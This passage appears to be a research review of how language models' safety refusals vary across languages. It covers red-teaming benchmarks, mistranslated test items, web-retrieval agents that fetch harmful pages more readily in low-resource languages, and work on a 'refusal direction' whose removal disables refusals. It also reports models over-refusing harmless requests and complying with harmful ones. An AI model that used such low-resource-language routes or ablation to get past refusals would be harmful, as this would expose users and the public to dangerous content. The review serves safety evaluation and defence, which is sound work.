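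They also refitted the statistical model nine times, each with a different reference language, and English remained the least safe for 19 to 22 configurations. They doubt that translation is responsible, because if translated requests were unfamiliar to models, the other languages would probably be less safe, not English. Every model also received the same translations, so bad translation can't easily explain why Grok and GPT showed opposite patterns.

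The result partly held up on a second benchmark, XSafety. English was again worst for 22 of 53 configurations, but eight Grok configurations dropped out of that group and eight GPT ones joined it. Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the pattern isn't peculiar to Grok on MultiJail. It also means that whether a given model fails most in English depends on which requests the tester picks. However, XSafety covers partly different languages, and they collected only one answer per request there, so some of the change may be noise.

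Zhang and colleagues say they have no mechanistic account of why some models fail most in English. They suggest that developers may have aimed for different balances of helpfulness and safety. That could explain why Grok is less safe overall, but not why the difference is largest in English. An untested possibility is that some developers train for helpfulness mostly in English, and the resulting willingness to comply carries over to Bengali no better than refusal does.

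Answers in low-resource languages were also less consistent. Over ten runs of the same request, models switched between safe and unsafe more often in Javanese, Bengali and Swahili than in English. An average rate hides this. Suppose 10% of answers are unsafe in each of two languages. In one, the same tenth of the requests fail every time, and in the other, every request fails one time in ten. Someone who tries each request ten times will get unsafe answers to 10% of them in the first language and to

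1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

in the second. Inconsistent refusal is therefore weaker protection against a persistent user than the average suggests, and a benchmark that asks each question once can't detect it.

### Mistranslated and harmless test items

Zhang and colleagues had speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali rate 945 translations from MultiJail. Although native translators had produced them, the raters found problems in 11% and rated 40 as poor or unintelligible. One Bengali translation turned a request about selling illegal drugs into a question about selling medicine.

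Even so, translation quality explains only about 1% of the variation in τ. Automated quality scores had a correlation of roughly −0.10 with τ, which squares to 0.01, and the native speakers' ratings barely correlated with it. Most of the translations were good, and a fault in a few items can't explain much of the variation across thousands, even if it distorts those few badly. Badly translated requests had an average τ of 0.58, against 0.13 for well-translated ones. Zhang and colleagues also found six severe mistranslations among the most extreme values, where they would have expected about two by chance.

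A single mistranslated request can matter a lot. In the Bengali translation, a request about stealing a car became a question about warming one up, yet its τ was 8.2, far above the 1.5 in the worked example. Losing the harmful meaning should have made the request easier to answer safely. Perhaps models answered the harmless question and the judge marked their answers unsafe, or perhaps they inferred the original meaning but missed the cue to refuse.

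The same request accounts for seven of the 15 highest τ values in the study. Among the 100 highest, theft has the largest average τ (4.02, over 18 entries), and Zhang and colleagues suggest that physical harms such as theft and weapons carry over between languages less well than abstract ones such as discrimination. Without those seven entries, the average for theft would be about 2.1, close to the 2.2 for discrimination. Weapons would still be higher, at 2.7, so the data would still support the suggestion, but less strongly. Mistranslation does not fully explain the high values for this request, because the Thai version had a τ of 7.9 and was not among the six severe mistranslations.

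Culture may affect a model's answers even when the translation is accurate. The native speakers reviewed 30 perfectly translated requests with extreme τ values and judged that 12 referred to something foreign to the culture or sounded less threatening in it. For instance, a question about an American identity number has no close equivalent in Bengali. The sample is small, and Zhang and colleagues present culture only as a plausible contributor.

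Some test items are not harmful in any language. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of MultiJail's 315 English requests as harmless or open to a harmless reading, including one from someone who wanted to protect a credit card from criminals. Chouldechova and colleagues found the same problem in an English jailbreak benchmark. Of the ten requests in its political activities category, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy if answered, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Harmless items reward over-refusal, since a model that refuses to explain how to protect a credit card scores as safe. They can also create a false gap between languages if a model refuses more readily in Arabic than in English, as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

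### How incomprehension passes for safety

A judge that looks only for harmful content counts both nonsense and refusals as safe, so a model can have a low unsafe-response rate because it understood very little.

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, measured harm and comprehension separately. They gave six models 400 openly harmful requests in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English. Two native speakers per language marked a 30% sample of the answers for harm and, independently, for whether the model had understood the request. The table covers four of the models, giving the share of unsafe answers first and the share that showed understanding second.

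| Model | English | Yoruba | Nigerian Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% / 98% | 6% / 92% | 12% / 98% |
| GPT-4o mini | 18% / 50% | 41% / 72% | 23% / 55% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% / 82% | 11% / 8% | 46% / 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13% / 99% | 1% / 8% | 28% / 87% |

Qwen3-32B had the lowest rate of unsafe answers in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the requests and refused 1%. Gemini 2.0 Flash also had a low unsafe rate, but it understood nearly everything and refused 55% of the time. Only Gemini's low rate is meaningful evidence of safety. GPT-4o mini understood Yoruba fairly well, but its refusal rate fell from 47% in English to 1% in Yoruba, and its unsafe rate more than doubled.

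Llama 3.1 8B gives far more unsafe answers in English than in a low-resource language, as Zhang and colleagues found with Grok. In Llama, incomprehension of the low-resource language does explain the difference, so researchers need to check for incomprehension separately in each model that shows this pattern.

The comprehension scores are imperfect. GPT-4o mini surely understands more than half of English requests, but it refused 47% of them, and the annotators may often have marked a bare refusal as showing no understanding. Refusals can't explain Qwen3-32B's low score in Yoruba, because it hardly refused anything in that language. Llama 3.1 8B gave more unsafe answers in Yoruba (11%) than answers showing comprehension (8%), possibly because it sometimes copied the request back word for word, and a copied insult would still be unsafe.

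### Agents that retrieve web pages

When an agent that can open web pages receives a harmful request, it decides whether to fetch a page and what to write after reading it. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured these two decisions separately in ten models and seven languages: English, Chinese, Hindi, Swahili, Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole. They paired 296 harmful requests with web pages that directly assist with the harm. In the main experiment, they translated only the request and left the page, the system prompt and the description of the retrieval tool in English.

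The models fetched the page for 46.9% of the harmful requests in English and 67.4% on average in the other six languages. Every model's average across those six languages was higher than its English rate. Counting tool calls doesn't require a judge, so judge error can't have produced the increase.

To test whether models simply use tools more readily in Igbo, whatever the request, Nawal and colleagues also asked for harmless summaries of the same pages. Four closed models, available only through their developers' services, fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests in both English and Igbo. For harmful requests, the rate rose from 39.1% in English to 73.3% in Igbo. The gap between harmless and harmful requests shrank from 56.5 percentage points to 22.0, so these models were much worse at telling the two apart in Igbo. In Chinese and Hindi, the gap stayed above 50 points.

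Mistranslation explains little of the increase in unsafe answers. Only 74% of the Igbo translations passed a strict automated check for fully keeping both the meaning and the harmful intent. When Nawal and colleagues kept only the requests that all three judge models accepted, the increase for Igbo across ten models was still 23.3 points, down from 27.5. However, no native speaker checked the translated requests, and using a second translation tool cut the smaller Hindi increase for the four closed models from 4.3 points to 1.0.

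Fetching a page is harmless in itself, and a model can still refuse after reading it. In the closed models, the share of harmful answers after a fetch rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi and 60.7% in the four lower-resource languages. In four small open-weight models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, it fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the lower-resource languages, which might suggest that these models become safer in those languages.

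Nawal and colleagues tested that by asking the models, without any tool, to state in English what each harmful request asked for. The small models did this correctly for 99% of the English requests but only 10% to 48% of those in lower-resource languages, depending on the language. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, harm on the lower-resource requests they understood was about the same as on the English versions (71% against 68%). Harm fell only on requests they had not understood, from 64% in English to 54%. The 54% is still high, probably because the English page already contained the harmful material and a model could pass it on without understanding the request.

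In Lao, the small models looked less safe on one measure and safer on the other. They fetched the page for nearly every request but were then less likely to give a harmful answer. Both results may have happened because the models didn't know what the user wanted. The drop in harmful answers after a fetch didn't make the small models safer to deploy, because the share of harmful requests that ended in a harmful answer based on the page still rose from 32% in English to between 45% and 51% in the lower-resource languages.

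In a further experiment, the request was in English and the models had to answer in the language of a translated page. An automated audit sorted the answers that the judge had labelled non-harmful. Among 200 Chinese and Hindi answers from the four small models, only 40.0% were real refusals. In another 51.5%, the model either declined because of language difficulties or failed to produce a usable answer, and the rest contained some harmful content. The 51.5% falls to 34.5% without the vague, general answers, some of which may have been deliberate evasions. In Igbo and Swahili, real refusals made up 17.9%. For the closed models, the share of real refusals was above 75% in all four languages, so a low unsafe-response rate is much stronger evidence that these models refuse harmful requests.

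Humans have not checked the audit's labels. Native speakers checked the harm labels only in English, Chinese and Hindi, where they agreed with the judge on 78% to 85% of answers. The tool-use result is more reliable than any of the figures about what the models wrote.

### Does less training data mean less safety?

The amount of training data in a language is a poor guide to its unsafe-response rate. English has more web text and more safety data than any other language, yet it had the highest unsafe-response rate for 6 of the 16 models Zhang and colleagues tested. Given one safe and one unsafe answer, a predictor that uses only their language ranks them correctly about 53% of the time, little better than chance. The full item response model ranks them correctly 94% of the time. For a language it has no data on, where it can use only what it has learned about the models and the requests,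 it is still correct 87.5% of the time. In these ten languages, then, the model and the request matter far more to whether an answer is safe than the language does.

The evidence supports the claim better if "safety" means telling harmful requests from harmless ones. In the retrieval study, tool use on harmful requests rose by 7 points in Chinese, 11 in Hindi, 19 in Swahili and 27 to 30 in Igbo, Lao and Haitian Creole. The increases were generally larger in languages with less web text. Akinode and colleagues found no clear trend across African languages in unsafe answers alone, but the combined total of unsafe and off-target answers tended to be larger in languages with fewer resources. Aziz and colleagues found that models often comply with harmful requests in low-resource languages while still answering harmless ones, so confusion is not the only problem. This raises the question of what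 information about the harm the models represent internally.

Even so, models differ too much for the amount of web text alone to explain the outcome. In the retrieval study, two open-weight models with about 30 billion parameters, Qwen-3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, fetched pages for 33% of harmful requests in English and 40% in the lower-resource languages. For the closed models, the rate rose from 39% to 71%.

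Scarce pretraining text can lower the rate of unsafe answers, while scarce safety data raises it. The worst case may therefore be a language that the model understands well but in which it has learned little about refusing. Qwen3-32B gave unsafe answers to 1% of requests in Yoruba, 28% in Nigerian Pidgin and 13% in English. This comparison is only suggestive, because Pidgin differs from Yoruba in much more than the amount of text. But a developer who adds Yoruba text to pretraining without adding Yoruba safety data should expect unsafe answers in Yoruba to become more common, at least at first.

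## What models represent internally when a harmful request is not in English

When a model answers a harmful request in Amharic that it refuses in English, it may have failed to recognise the harm, or it may have recognised it and still not refused. The answer looks the same in both cases, so a benchmark can't distinguish between them, however good its translations and judge are. A model that doesn't recognise harm in Amharic has to learn to, probably from much more Amharic text, whereas one that already does might need only a small adjustment to make it refuse.

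To find out which it is, researchers examine the numbers a model computes between reading a request and answering it. This requires access to the model's weights, so most studies use small open-weight models.

### The harmfulness direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers, which the next layer uses as input. Researchers call this list an activation, and one can think of it as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

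To look for harm in that space, researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model and record the activation at the same layer each time, usually at the end of the prompt. They average each set and subtract one average from the other:

v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Here μ_H is the average for the harmful prompts, μ_N is the average for the harmless ones, and dividing by the length of the difference gives v a length of 1. The result is the harmfulness direction, which points from the harmless prompts towards the harmful ones. A new prompt x with activation h(x) then gets a harmfulness score:

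s(x) = h(x) · v

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, and the averages were as follows for English and another language, L.

| | Harmless average | Harmful average | Harmless score | Harmful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | 1.4 | 6.4 |
| Language L | (−1, 0.5) | (1, 3) | −0.2 | 3.0 |

The English averages differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). The typical harmful English request scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the typical harmful request in L scores 3.0. If the model refuses whenever the score is above 3.9, halfway between the two English average scores, it refuses the English request and answers the one in L. But harmful requests in L score well above harmless ones, and a threshold of about 1.5 would separate them.

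Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, showed that a direction computed this way affects whether chat models refuse requests. When they removed it from the activations, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and when they added it, the models refused harmless ones. These results show that the link between the score and refusal is causal and not only a correlation, which is why many papers call v the refusal direction.

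### One direction for many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025; not the XSafety team) tested whether a direction computed in one language affects refusal in others. They machine-translated harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages and ran most of their tests on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B.

Removing the English direction made the models answer many more harmful requests in every language. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts had the same effect, and the models then answered roughly 90% or more of the harmful requests in languages where they normally refuse. Adding a direction brought the share of harmful requests answered close to zero in most languages. The effect was weaker in Yoruba, where adding the English direction to Gemma cut the share from 58% to 28%.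 The directions for different languages were roughly parallel.

If the languages share a direction, it is puzzling that models refuse less in some of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that harmful and harmless prompts are poorly separated outside English, so the signal to refuse is weak. They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is higher when two groups of points are compact and far apart. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B:

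| Language | Harmful requests not refused | Separation (silhouette score) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9% | 0.50 |
| German | 3.5% | 0.22 |
| Thai | 10.0% | 0.24 |
| Chinese | 11.9% | 0.23 |
| Yoruba | 82.9% | 0.32 |

English has the cleanest separation between harmful and harmless prompts and the fewest failures, but the other four languages don't fit the explanation that better separation reduces failures. Yoruba has better separation than German but more than twenty times the failure rate, so this measure can't explain the difference between them. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's score to harmful prompts that lie close together but not far from the harmless ones.

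Another of their results suggests that position matters more than separation. The harmful prompts that the models answered lay between the refused prompts and the harmless ones. When Wang and colleagues shifted these prompts towards the refused group, the models refused at least 75% of them in each of six languages. Before the shift, the prompts apparently didn't lie far enough in that direction, like the requests in L above.

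The 82.9% figure also overstates the danger, because it includes every response that wasn't a refusal, and Llama 3.1 8B showed little understanding of Yoruba in Anyanwu and colleagues' test.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14, so it was unclear whether Yoruba was an exception. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B with Belarusian, Bashkir (a Turkic language of Russia) and Tajik. The model failed to refuse 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik.

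The Belarusian direction was nearly parallel to the English one, and adding the English direction cut failures in Belarusian from 25% to 1%. In Bashkir and Tajik, adding the English direction cut failures only to 41% and 43%. Directions computed from Bashkir or Tajik prompts had no reliable effect on refusal in any language, including their own.

Separation matches the failures more closely in Ivanova's results than in the 2025 study. The silhouette scores were 0.36 for English, 0.17 for Belarusian and below 0.1 for Yoruba, Tajik and Bashkir. Ivanova tested only one model and had no native speakers to check the translations, so the results can't establish a general rule, but they show that Yoruba is not the only exception.

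### Harm that the model registers without refusing

To test whether models recognize harmful requests across languages, Aziz, Hanif and Koto extended the same prompt set to 23 languages and ran it on the same three small models, with 572 harmful and 500 harmless test prompts per language. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones.

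| Model | Harmful refused, high-resource | Harmful refused, medium-resource | Harmful refused, low-resource | Harmless refused, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% | 5.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% | 13.5% |

GPT-4o mini judged whether each answer was a refusal. Its labels matched the human annotators' on 92.5% of a sample of 600. In most of its errors, it labeled an answer a refusal when the annotators did not, so the true refusal rates are probably a little lower than measured. It also counted garbled answers as non-refusals.

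Aziz and colleagues then computed one harmfulness direction from all ten high-resource languages and scored the low-resource prompts on it. They measured how well the scores separated harmful prompts from harmless ones using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages, and even the weakest low-resource results were far above chance. In some languages, the AUC was high but the refusal rate was below 25%.

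The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score in a language drops by the same amount. Aziz and colleagues found such a drop in all three models. Harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and fewer reached the range in which the model refuses. If the drop causes the failures, raising the scores should restore refusals. Adding the direction often did this in low-resource languages, though it took a larger addition than in high-resource ones, and the models still answered some requests.

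The paper's title calls these failures of action, not of representation. That description fits many of the results but not all of them. Qwen2.5 7B refused 4.4% of harmful Amharic requests and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its few refusals were unrelated to whether a request was harmful. In Yoruba, it refused about 40% of both.

The test may also make recognition look easier than it is. The harmful prompts come from collections of requests for help with crimes and other abuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The two sets differ in subject and style as well as in harm. A model that recognizes only a few words about weapons or hacking in a sentence could still give it a high score.

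### Recalibration with 32 examples per class

If the scores are merely too low, a model should need only a little data in the new language to correct them. Aziz and colleagues built a correction on this idea. It changes no weights, unlike methods that edit them to carry safety into other languages, and it works as follows:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of the ten high-resource languages. The ten differ slightly, so a prompt gets ten coordinates instead of a single score.
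2. Train a simple classifier on these coordinates, using the high-resource prompts plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless prompts in the target language, and use the same data to choose the threshold between harmful and harmless.
3. When a request arrives, classify it. If the classifier labels it harmful, add the harmfulness direction, which moves the request towards the range where the model refuses in high-resource languages. If the label is harmless, take the direction out, to prevent over-refusal.

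To compare methods, they used selectivity:

selectivity = % of harmful requests refused − % of harmless requests refused

A model that refuses everything or answers everything scores 0, and a perfect model scores 100. The two baselines, CAST and AdaSteer, are earlier methods that also adjust activations while the model runs. The table gives averages over three models and six low-resource languages.

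| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 43.9% | 9.9% | 34.0 |
| AdaSteer, same training data | 59.6% | 52.8% | 6.8 |
| CAST, same training data | 51.9% | 18.3% | 33.6 |
| Recalibration, high-resource data only | 54.5% | 10.1% | 44.4 |
| Recalibration with 32 examples per class | 67.2% | 12.7% | 54.5 |

Neither baseline, CAST or AdaSteer, did better than no intervention. CAST raised refusals of harmful requests by eight points, but it raised refusals of harmless requests by as much. AdaSteer's selectivity of 6.8 is partly a result of retraining it on the new data. With its developers' released directions, its selectivity averages about 29, which is still below the 34 without intervention. The recalibration's 20-point gain over no intervention is therefore a better measure of its value than its 48-point lead over AdaSteer.

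The examples in the target language mattered most for Llama. With high-resource data alone, the method lowered Llama's selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0, but adding the 64 examples raised it to 41.5. Gemma's selectivity rose from 60.1 to 79.6 and Qwen's from 15.3 to 42.4.

Aziz and colleagues also report that the intervention preserved general ability, because the models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed. But each question on the test has four options, so guessing would score 25%, and the models scored between 23% and 35% before the intervention. Those scores had little room to fall, so the test can't show much damage. If the scores are accurate, they also suggest that these models understand little of what people ask them in Amharic or Yoruba.

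The remaining failures had different causes in different models. For Gemma, 94% were harmful requests that the classifier had labelled harmless, so a better classifier would catch them. For Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had labelled correctly but the model still didn't refuse after the direction was added. In Amharic, Qwen's classifier caught 84% of harmful requests, but its refusal rate reached only 32%. Getting Qwen to refuse in Amharic is therefore a bigger problem than recognising harm, and recalibration doesn't fully solve it.

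The method also worked on a different set of harmful prompts, IndoSafety, which covers Indonesian religion, politics and customs. Native speakers wrote or edited the prompts, which are in two varieties of Indonesian and three regional languages. Refusal rates rose from 6–16%, depending on the model, to 60–89%, and the classifier missed about 5% of the prompts. When both had the same examples, the classifier did at least as well as OMNIGuard, a larger classifier that also reads activations.

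### Weak alignment with English in four African languages

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They translated a set of harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the translations and wrote a second version of each with local references. They then computed a separate difference of means for each language and compared it with the English one, rather than scoring prompts on a shared direction.

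They used two measures, cosine similarity and the retained component. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are perpendicular and negative when they are more than 90 degrees apart. The retained component is the gap between a language's harmful and harmless scores on the English direction, as a percentage of the same gap in English. In the invented example, the gap is 3.2 in L and 5.0 in English, so L retains 64%.

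| Model | Swahili | Amharic | Hausa | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | −7.4% | −1.6% | 5.8% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.4% | 2.1% | −0.6% | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −1.1% | −1.2% | 1.0% | 8.6% |

The table shows the retained component for the plain translations. Apart from Swahili in Llama, every value is below 10%, and half of them are negative, which means harmful prompts scored slightly lower than harmless ones. The localised versions gave similar results. Oppong and colleagues conclude that these languages share no universal representation of harm with English.

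They also computed the probability that the models would produce one of several standard refusals, which averaged about 1%. This measure misses refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language, and Qwen answered some Twi questions in French.

### Whether the two studies contradict each other

Oppong and colleagues, like Aziz and colleagues, think that the models understand many of the harmful requests but don't connect that understanding to refusal. The two studies' measurements conflict, however, even though both cover Swahili and Amharic in Qwen and Llama. A retained component of −1% means that the English direction doesn't separate the average harmful prompt from the average harmless one. But Aziz and colleagues found good separation in every low-resource language on a direction that should be close to the English one.

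| | Aziz and colleagues | Oppong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B |
| Low-resource languages | Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala, Yoruba | Swahili, Amharic, Hausa, Twi |
| Harmful prompts | Machine translations | Translations corrected by native speakers, and localised versions |
| Harmless prompts | One English set, translated into every language | Different datasets for English, Twi and Amharic, and a fourth for Hausa and Swahili |
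| Reference direction | Ten high-resource languages together | English |
| Main measure | Whether harmful prompts score above harmless ones | Whether each language's direction matches the English one |
| Interventions | Yes | No |

The conflict most likely comes from the harmless prompts. Oppong and colleagues took the Twi ones from a collection of translated sentences and the English ones from a set of prompts built for safety research. Subtracting the averages of such different texts gives directions that reflect the type of text as well as the harm. The Twi and English directions could therefore differ even if the model represented harm identically in both languages. The choice of layer could also matter for Llama, where the two teams measured six layers apart, but their results for Qwen disagree even though they measured at neighbouring layers.

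The same choice may also explain why the plain and localised versions of the harmful questions gave almost the same direction in each language, with cosines of 0.95 or more. Both directions are measured from the same harmless average. If that average is far from both sets of questions because it comes from unrelated text, the two directions will be nearly parallel however the model represents the local references.

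The mismatch can't explain all the evidence of weak alignment. Ivanova used translations of the same prompts in every language and still found that the Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba directions diverged substantially from the English one. But adding the English direction more than halved the failures in Bashkir and Tajik. The English direction can therefore affect a model's behavior in another language even when the two languages' directions have low similarity. Nobody appears to have repeated the African study with matched harmless prompts, which would be needed to settle the conflict.

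The claim that the models understand the requests also needs better evidence. Oppong and colleagues cite Mistral's Swahili answer about selling stolen goods as proof that the model understood and complied, but they write in their notes beside the example that it understood one version poorly and the other not at all.

### Why readable information may go unused

If a classifier can detect harm from a model's activations, those activations contain information about harm, but the model may not use that information. Activations contain a lot of information that has little to do with any particular decision, and researchers add the classifier and train it separately.

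Intervening on a direction gives stronger evidence, but adding it and removing it test different things. If adding the direction makes a model refuse, the model can respond to it, at least when it is added strongly enough. Removing the direction tests whether the model's ordinary refusals depend on it. Removal is the more informative test, but it can show little in Tajik, where the model almost never refuses. Adding any direction strongly can also disrupt a model, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of adding a random direction.

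Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, studied Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and Indian languages. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one on a similar subject, so that a difference in topic was less likely to be mistaken for recognition of harm. In the middle layers, the harmfulness directions for English and five Indian languages were close to parallel, with an average cosine of 0.90, but the difference between harmful and harmless prompts was about a third smaller in the Indian languages than in English.

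The change in activations that accompanies a refusal came mostly in later layers and was almost perpendicular to the harmfulness direction. This is possible because later layers can turn one signal into a quite different one. The harmfulness direction still affected whether the model refused. When Kompella and Mahajan added it at every step of writing the answer, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered, and only 4% of the harmless ones. Adding a random direction of the same size produced refusals in about 13% of cases.

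So this model shares a harm signal across languages, but something between that signal and the refusal works less well in Indian languages. One possible weak point is the model's experts, specialised sub-networks of which only a few process each token. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in the middle layers, but hardly at all in the last layer. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Languages shared far more safety-related features in the middle layers than in the early ones, and in the late layers English shared the fewest with the others. If developers mostly train refusal in English, it may come to depend on late-layer processing that other languages use less, but neither study tested that.

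### From small models to frontier ones

Much of this evidence comes from Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which date from 2024 and are far smaller than current commercial models. One reason to expect frontier models to differ is better comprehension. In the retrieval study by Nawal and colleagues, models with around 30 billion parameters and closed models correctly restated 60% to 95% of harmful requests in the lower-resource languages, far more than the small models did. Incomprehension is therefore a less likely explanation when a larger model fails to refuse.

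Refusal may also work differently in models that reason before they answer. Sarvam-30B does most of its reasoning in English even when the request and the answer are in an Indian language. Kompella and Mahajan found that adding the harmfulness direction once, while the model reads the request, had no lasting effect, so they had to add it at every step. A single score at the end of the prompt, as in the studies of smaller models, could miss a decision made while the model is writing.

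Frontier developers may also have trained refusal in many more languages, which could change where the weakness lies or remove it. In Akinode and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.8 rarely gave unsafe answers to plain Yoruba requests, so there is much less failure to explain. Outside researchers can't examine these models' activations, but they can check whether larger open-weight models show the same pattern. There is little evidence so far. Kompella and Mahajan's second test model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, answered 28% of harmful requests in Indian languages and 7% in English. It had a similar late-layer structure, but amplifying the components that produce refusal raised its refusal rate only to 59% before the text began to break down.

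## Training experiments that extend safety to more languages

If models fail in Hausa because their safety training left it out, adding Hausa to the training should make them safer in that language. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) made an early test of this idea in *The Language Barrier*, with discouraging results. They started with the base version of Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model that had been pretrained but not safety-trained. They machine-translated an English set of preferred and rejected answers and trained the model on equal amounts of this data in each of ten languages. Five were high-resource (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five were low-resource (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Urdu and Halh Mongolian).

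One version of the model received only supervised fine-tuning. Another also received RLHF, with a reward model trained on the translated comparisons. Shen and colleagues also tested Meta's own chat version, whose safety data was in an undisclosed mix of languages. They sorted the answers to harmful requests into harmful, harmless and irrelevant. The harm rates in the table exclude irrelevant answers, and the last two columns show how many answers were relevant.

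| Llama 2 7B | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Relevant, high-resource | Relevant, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base version | 77.4% | 80.4% | 33.0% | 24.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 57.4% | 70.6% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Fine-tuning, then RLHF | 66.0% | 78.0% | 33.8% | 23.6% |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 36.8% |

The base model was about equally unsafe in every language, so the gap appeared only with safety training. Supervised fine-tuning cut the harm rate by 20 points in high-resource languages and by 10 in low-resource ones. RLHF then undid much of the gain, probably because of the reward model, which chose the preferred answer over the rejected one 63% of the time in high-resource languages but only 49% in low-resource ones. That is no better than chance, so its scores gave RLHF almost no information about safety in the low-resource languages.

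Since every language had the same amount of safety data, Shen and colleagues attributed the limit to pretraining, arguing that the model had seen too little Igbo to learn from Igbo safety examples. They tested this by giving the same fine-tuning to ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual text. ALMA's harm rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both low-resource and high-resource languages, so the gap between the two groups stayed at 13.2 points. If scarce pretraining text were the main cause of the gap, the extra text should have narrowed it.

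Poor translation is another possible explanation. The languages had equal amounts of data, but a translation model with 1.3 billion parameters probably produced much worse Kamba than Spanish. If the translations blurred the difference between the safe and unsafe answers, a reward model would also score near chance.

Leaving out irrelevant answers also affects the harm rates. Multiplying each harm rate by the matching share of relevant answers gives a rough unsafe-response rate over all requests. In the low-resource languages, this rate is about 20% for the base version both before and after fine-tuning. In the high-resource languages, it is about 26% for the base version and 32% for Meta's chat version, which refuses far more often but also gives far more usable answers. Safety training that makes a model more capable can therefore raise the number of harmful answers while lowering the proportion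 of its relevant answers that are harmful.

### Training on one language or twelve

Later experiments with better models found larger gains. In *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026) varied the languages in the training data. They started from versions of Llama 3.1 whose refusals other developers had disabled by removing the refusal direction from the weights. They retrained these with DPO, using pairs in which the preferred answer was always a refusal. Each of 12 European languages had 2,889 training pairs and 1,400 harmful test prompts.

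The table shows unsafe-response rates. The "larger" languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese, and the "smaller" ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training data | Pairs | 8B, larger | 8B, smaller | 70B, larger | 70B, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusal disabled) | 0 | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
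| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training isn't enough, and the 70B results support this. After English-only training, 20% of responses in Slovenian were unsafe, compared with 1.5% after training on all twelve languages. But English data alone removed almost nine tenths of the unsafe answers in the smaller languages, so most of the refusal behaviour transferred.

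In the 8B model, English-only training did better in the smaller languages than training on all twelve languages. But many of the model's refusals may have been in English, since the share of answers in the user's own language fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. An English refusal still withholds the harmful content, but a Slovak speaker who asked about suicide may not be able to read the advice that comes with it.

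Several features of the experiment limit what we can conclude about language coverage. Adding languages also added training pairs, so the twelve-language model had twelve times as much data as the English-only one. Llama's original safety training may have left traces that removing one direction didn't erase, which would make refusal easier to restore in Polish than to teach from scratch. The prompts came in ten attack styles, so the results combine resistance to adversarial wording with safety on ordinary requests. The "smaller" languages are small only by European standards. Polish makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, so these results provide little evidence about Kamba.

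The models' scores on a multilingual knowledge test barely changed. For the 70B model, the average fell from 73.0% to 72.7% after training on all twelve languages. But a multiple-choice test can't detect over-refusal, which is a risk when every training example rewards a refusal.

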